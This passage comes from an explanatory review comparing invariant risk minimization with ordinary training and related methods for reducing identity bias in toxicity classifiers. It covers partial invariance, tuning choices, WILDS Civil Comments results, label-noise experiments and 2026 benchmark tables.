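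They then trained models on medical images after introducing a bias against one group of patients, and tested them on unaltered images. Over 660 training runs, they compared ERM with methods that remove group information. Removing group information improved accuracy only when the bias changed how a disease looked in one group and a model could easily tell the groups apart from the images. It helped little when the bias changed how common the disease was in one group, or how often that group's labels were wrong.

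The toxicity study had the "how common" kind of bias, since the team changed only how often comments about a group were toxic. The differences implied for an uncorrelated test are small, from a 2-point gain to a loss of nearly 2 points, which fits what Jones and colleagues found. The lack of any gain for the neurodiverse identity also fits, if that identity was hard to detect in the text. The comparison is loose, however, because Jones and colleagues studied images and did not test IRM.

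Wrong labels are a problem for the fairness measures too. Equalized odds treats the annotators' judgement as the truth, so a classifier that reproduced all their prejudices would have a distance of 0. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* warns that better algorithms may be unable to undo unfairness that comes from how people defined a task or collected its data.

Another objection is that IRM discards some information worth keeping. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance*, point out that the same words can be hateful when outsiders use them about a group and harmless in a discussion within it. The link between such a feature and toxicity varies across forums, so IRM would drop the feature even though it is informative on each forum. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023), cites the toxicity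 study among applications of IRM that seldom account for such cases.

Their remedy, partial invariance, sorts the environments into sets of similar ones and runs IRM separately within each set. They tested it in 2021 on 24 simulated environments, each with two classes of numbers that a classifier had to separate with a single cut-off. In one version, the class averages were 1 and 2 in the first environment and rose by 0.1 with each further one, so the best cut-off rose from 1.5 in the first environment to 3.8 in the last. Using more sets here lowered the average error but made the error rates less even across environments. When the environments were further apart and the classes easy to separate, partial invariance could improve both.

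The simulations show that using one rule for all environments can hurt performance when the environments really differ. They contain no text or demographic groups, and "fairness" means similar error rates across environments, so they cannot show how much performance would suffer in comment moderation. Choraria and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to choose the sets in real data, or how to tell which set a new example belongs to.

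The 2023 tests used dates or other side information for this purpose. In one test, models trained on houses built from 1910 to 1970 predicted the prices of newer houses. Training IRM only on those built from 1930 onwards cut its average squared error from 0.522 to 0.427. But the same restriction cut ERM's error from 0.475 to 0.431, so much of the benefit probably came from using more relevant data. Choraria and colleagues also ran tests on images and scientific text, but not on toxicity.

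If online forums were sorted by similarity, one set might contain only forums whose members routinely disparage minorities. A mention of a minority would then reliably predict toxicity throughout that set, so IRM would keep identity as a feature. The classifier would again be more likely to label harmless comments about minorities on those forums as toxic.

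## Has the advantage held up in later tests on toxicity data?

In later tests on toxicity data, IRM has done little better than simpler remedies and sometimes worse than ERM. This may be partly because of how researchers chose each method's settings, which was already an issue in the 2020 study.

### How the 2020 comparison was tuned

For each training method, Adragna and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of the settings that must be fixed before training, such as the number of training steps or IRM's penalty weight λ. They threw out any combination that overfitted, which they defined as a gap of more than 0.05 between the loss on training comments and on held-out comments from the same environments. From the rest, they chose the combination with the highest combined accuracy on in-distribution and test data, averaged over five trials.

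The team chose its settings on test data, which researchers usually avoid, because the task allows no separate data with the reversed correlation. They hoped that trying a fixed maximum of 50 combinations would limit how closely they could fit the settings to the test set. They also wanted a fair comparison with IRM, which Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned the same way.

The procedure can favour IRM even though both methods had 50 tries. Raising λ lowers accuracy on the training environments in order to raise it elsewhere. An experimenter with data from only the training environments would see the loss, 3 to 6 points in this study, but not the gain, and would probably lower λ. The 2020 results therefore show what IRM can do when the experimenter already has labelled data from the new setting.

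According to the paper, the rule about overfitting mattered most for ERM. An ERM model that memorizes its training comments can score about 50% on the test environment, better than one that has learned to rely on identity. Discarding the models that memorize makes sense because guessing would do as well, but it also lowers ERM's score. The effect is small in the main experiment. If ERM had scored 50% for Black instead of 48.2%, IRM's lead would have been 8.1 points instead of 9.9. The effect could be much larger in the experiment that gave the models the identity directly, where an ERM score of 50% would cut IRM's lead for Black from 17.2 points to 6.

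Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, measured how much it helps to tune on data from the new setting. They trained toxicity classifiers on Civil Comments and used them to filter text written by the language model GPT-3. They compared ERM with three methods related to IRM, but did not test IRM itself. One of the three was risk extrapolation, which penalizes differences in average loss between environments. The other two make features statistically similar across environments.

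In one test, GPT-3 completed prompts about a member of some profession making a hateful or controversial statement in a heated conversation, and human annotators labelled the results. When Zheng and colleagues chose the penalty weight using held-out training data, no method improved significantly on ERM. Risk extrapolation, with environments based on the comments' metadata, had a loss of 1.01, compared with 0.99 for ERM. When they chose the weight using a sample of GPT-3's output, they picked 10 instead of 1, and risk extrapolation's loss fell to 0.69, compared with 1.02 for ERM.

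Even then, the filter was not clearly better at finding toxic text. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a filter catches toxic text without raising false alarms, was 0.18, compared with 0.14 for ERM. The filter's score also varied widely between runs. Most of the improvement came from less overconfident predictions. On a second set of prompts, taken from web pages, no method improved significantly on ERM with either way of tuning.

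Results in image classification are similar. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel cite a study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who tuned many methods carefully and on equal terms and found that neither IRM nor other invariant learning methods consistently beat ERM.

Better tuning can't help if a model can satisfy the penalty while using the wrong features, which *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* had already found to be possible with IRMv1. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel also cite Rosenfeld and colleagues, who showed that on some nonlinear datasets the IRMv1 penalty has several optima, not all of them invariant. At a non-invariant optimum, a model can still rely on a spurious correlation.

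### Tests on unaltered comments

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) made Civil Comments a standard test in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets. They describe the toxicity study as a proof of concept on a simplified version of the data, whereas their own version keeps the natural proportions of toxic comments and identity mentions. For each of eight identities, they measured accuracy separately on the toxic and the harmless comments that mention it, which gives 16 overlapping groups. A model's worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these 16 figures.

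They trained DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, in several ways:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Reweighting by label | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Reweighting by label and Black identity | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| IRM | 88.8% | 66.3% |
| Group DRO, by label and Black identity | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Reweighting by label shows the model toxic and harmless comments equally often and requires no identity annotations in training. This alone raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training to reduce the loss of the worst-off group.

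IRM beat ERM by 10 points, but Koh and colleagues had combined it with reweighting by label and Black identity. The IRM penalty added 0.1 points over that reweighting alone, far less than the variation between runs. When they tuned the penalty weight, they also ended up with the smallest value they tried, λ = 1.

However, their choice of environments made it hard for IRM to do well. The four environments were toxic comments that mention Black people, harmless comments that do, and toxic and harmless comments that don't. IRM requires comments with the same features to have the same average label in every environment. Because the average label was 1 in both toxic environments and 0 in both harmless ones, only features that perfectly separated toxic from harmless comments could meet this condition. This division suits Group DRO, which only requires each comment to be assigned to a group. But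 the results provide little evidence about how IRM performs with environments like those of the 2020 study, each of which contained all four kinds of comment.

The WILDS results also show that low worst-group accuracy doesn't always mean that a classifier flags harmless comments about minorities. ERM did poorly on toxic comments in general, because they are a small part of the data. For example, it recognized only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam. Reweighting by label corrects this by making the model readier to label comments toxic, and the differences in false alarms are then easy to see. These are the error rates for a version of Group DRO that balanced only the two labels and performed about as well as reweighting by label:

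| Identity mentioned | Share of comments that are toxic | Harmless comments labelled toxic | Toxic comments let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 27.8% | 20.4% |
| White | 28% | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Muslim | 23% | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Male | 15% | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Other religions | 15% | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| Female | 14% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| Christian | 9% | 7.4% | 30.8% |

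The false alarm rate rises almost in step with the share of toxic comments. A harmless comment that mentions Black people was nearly four times as likely to be flagged as one that mentions Christians. We would expect this pattern from a classifier that treats identity as a sign of toxicity. But the table doesn't prove that the model relied on identity, because harmless comments on the more contentious subjects may also be closer to being toxic or have less reliable labels. The equalized odds distance between comments about Black people and comments about Christians is about 15%.

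### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel tried a different approach on the WILDS version of the data, forming environments without identity annotations. They trained an ordinary ERM classifier as a reference model, then divided the training comments into two environments so that the reference model would violate IRM's condition as much as possible. On this dataset, the division put the comments that the reference model had classified correctly in one environment and those it had misclassified in the other. Comments with high toxicity scores are therefore toxic in the first environment and harmless in the second.

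In the second stage, they trained a new model on the two environments. They used Group DRO for this, not IRM, so the new model had to do better on the kinds of comment that the reference model got wrong. They reported these test accuracies:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.0% | 61.6% |
| Inferred environments and Group DRO | 90.5% | 67.0% |
| Group DRO with identity annotations | 89.0% | 69.8% |

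The inferred environments gave about two thirds of the gain that Group DRO achieved with the annotations. The method still used some identity annotations indirectly, because the researchers tuned every model on worst-group accuracy in a validation set.

It's unclear how much of the gain has to do with identity. Toxic comments are overrepresented among ERM's mistakes on this dataset, so giving those mistakes more weight has partly the same effect as reweighting by label. The table doesn't include label reweighting, a simpler method that reached 69.2% in WILDS. That figure isn't directly comparable with the table's results, because the ERM baselines differ by more than 5 points.

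### Adding wrong labels

Colored MNIST suited IRM partly because a quarter of its labels were wrong. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) explains why wrong labels can push ERM towards a spurious correlation. Suppose a spurious feature agrees with the correct label in 850 of 1,000 training examples, and the model is flexible enough to memorize every example its rule gets wrong. If all the labels are correct, a model that uses the dependable feature has nothing to memorize, while one that uses the spurious feature must memorize 150 examples. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the first model must memorize 250 examples and the second 325, so the dependable feature's advantage halves from 150 examples to 75.

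IRMv1 resists this kind of memorization. For a single toxic comment with score φ and predicted probability of toxicity σ, Qiao and Low's formula for the IRMv1 update comes to the ERM update multiplied by

1 + 2λφ(1 − σ)(φσ − 1).

At λ = 100, this factor is negative when σ is between just over 50% and about 78%. In that range, training lowers the score of a toxic comment instead of raising it. Qiao and Low suggest that only patterns shared by most of the data can overcome this effect. Their argument is simplified, because the real penalty averages over all the examples in an environment.

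Their results on Colored MNIST fit the theory. With no labels flipped, ERM scored 97.1% in the reversed test environment and IRM 96.8%. With a quarter flipped, ERM scored 39.5% and IRM 73.2%.

The advantage disappeared on Civil Comments. In the version closest to the 2020 design, Qiao and Low formed two training environments with natural comments, one containing twice as many comments from the minority groups as the other. They defined the groups by toxicity and mention of Black people. Worst-group accuracy was:

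| Training labels flipped | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 60.3% | 73.3% |
| 10% | 59.8% | 54.8% | 60.2% |
| 25% | 52.5% | 50.3% | 52.2% |

IRM came last at every noise level. Its results varied a lot between trials, with a standard error of 4.5 points when no labels were flipped, so it is uncertain how far behind it was. Qiao and Low call these figures error rates in the text but accuracies in the table's caption. They must be accuracies, because they fall as the noise increases.

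A second version used the groups themselves as environments, as in WILDS, and IRM was about 1 point behind ERM throughout. The noise-free figures in this version, 89.8% for ERM and 89.2% for IRM, are about 20 points higher than other researchers' worst-group results, so they should be treated with caution.

Qiao and Low suggest that natural environments may differ too little for IRM to work. In two image datasets that they divided in the same way, the strength of the spurious correlation differed by less than 2 percentage points between environments, compared with 10 points in Colored MNIST and the toxicity study. This agrees with Grunenwald and colleagues' finding that IRM does better when the difference is larger.

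### Results from 2026

The most favourable recent result for IRM comes from Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. They asked what happens when developers know about only one of the identities that matter. They tuned each method on groups defined by that identity and then measured worst-group accuracy over all the identities:

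| Known identity | ERM | Class-balanced retraining | IRM | Group DRO | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.0% | 62.8% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| LGBTQ | 48.0% | 63.1% | 64.4% | 62.9% | 66.8% |
| Muslim | 48.0% | 61.5% | 63.6% | 63.3% | 65.2% |

MARLA, their own method, keeps the ERM model and adds a small correction. The correction is limited to the features that vary most among comments where the model gives the correct label a low probability.

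IRM led ERM by 16 to 19 points, but IRM had the known identity's annotations during training and ERM did not. Class-balanced retraining, which retrains the model's final layer on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, also trained without those annotations. It came within 1 to 4 points of IRM, and results varied by about that much between runs.

The ERM baseline is also unstable. In another comparison in the paper, without any identity information, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 63.2%, almost as high as IRM's 63.6% with Muslim as the known identity. ERM's average accuracy was lower in that comparison, at 85.4% instead of 92.3%, so that model probably labelled more comments toxic. The highest worst-group accuracy of any method in the paper was 72.9%, for MARLA when the researchers could tune it on all the identities.

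### Why natural and reversed correlations give different results

The 2020 study made identity a far stronger predictor of toxicity than it is in ordinary comments. In its pooled training data, 85% of comments that mentioned an identity were toxic, compared with 15% of those that didn't, so a mention multiplied the odds of toxicity by about 32. In the unadjusted data, a mention of Black people multiplies the odds by about 3. An ERM model trained on natural data therefore gains less accuracy from relying on identity, which leaves IRM less to correct.

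The 2020 team also balanced the labels before training either method, so half the comments in every environment were toxic. Their ERM baseline therefore already had the benefit of reweighting by label, which accounts for most of the improvement over ERM in WILDS. IRM still beat that baseline by up to 10 points in 2020, whereas in WILDS the IRM penalty added almost nothing to reweighting.

Invariance methods tend to help when experimenters reverse a strong correlation, though sometimes not enough to be useful. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3 add grammatical mistakes to toxic comments in the training data and to harmless comments in the test data. ERM classified only 6% of the test comments correctly. Risk extrapolation, with environments based on the number of mistakes, raised this to 16% at best, still far worse than guessing.

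Tests on natural data can miss a weakness that a reversed test would reveal. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) trained ERM classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs that mostly show waterbirds against water. The classifiers recognized 93.2% of the waterbirds from water scenes when Mansouri pasted the birds onto other water backgrounds, but only 40.6% when the new background was land. A toxicity classifier could likewise score well on today's comments and still fail on a forum where people talk about the same groups very differently.
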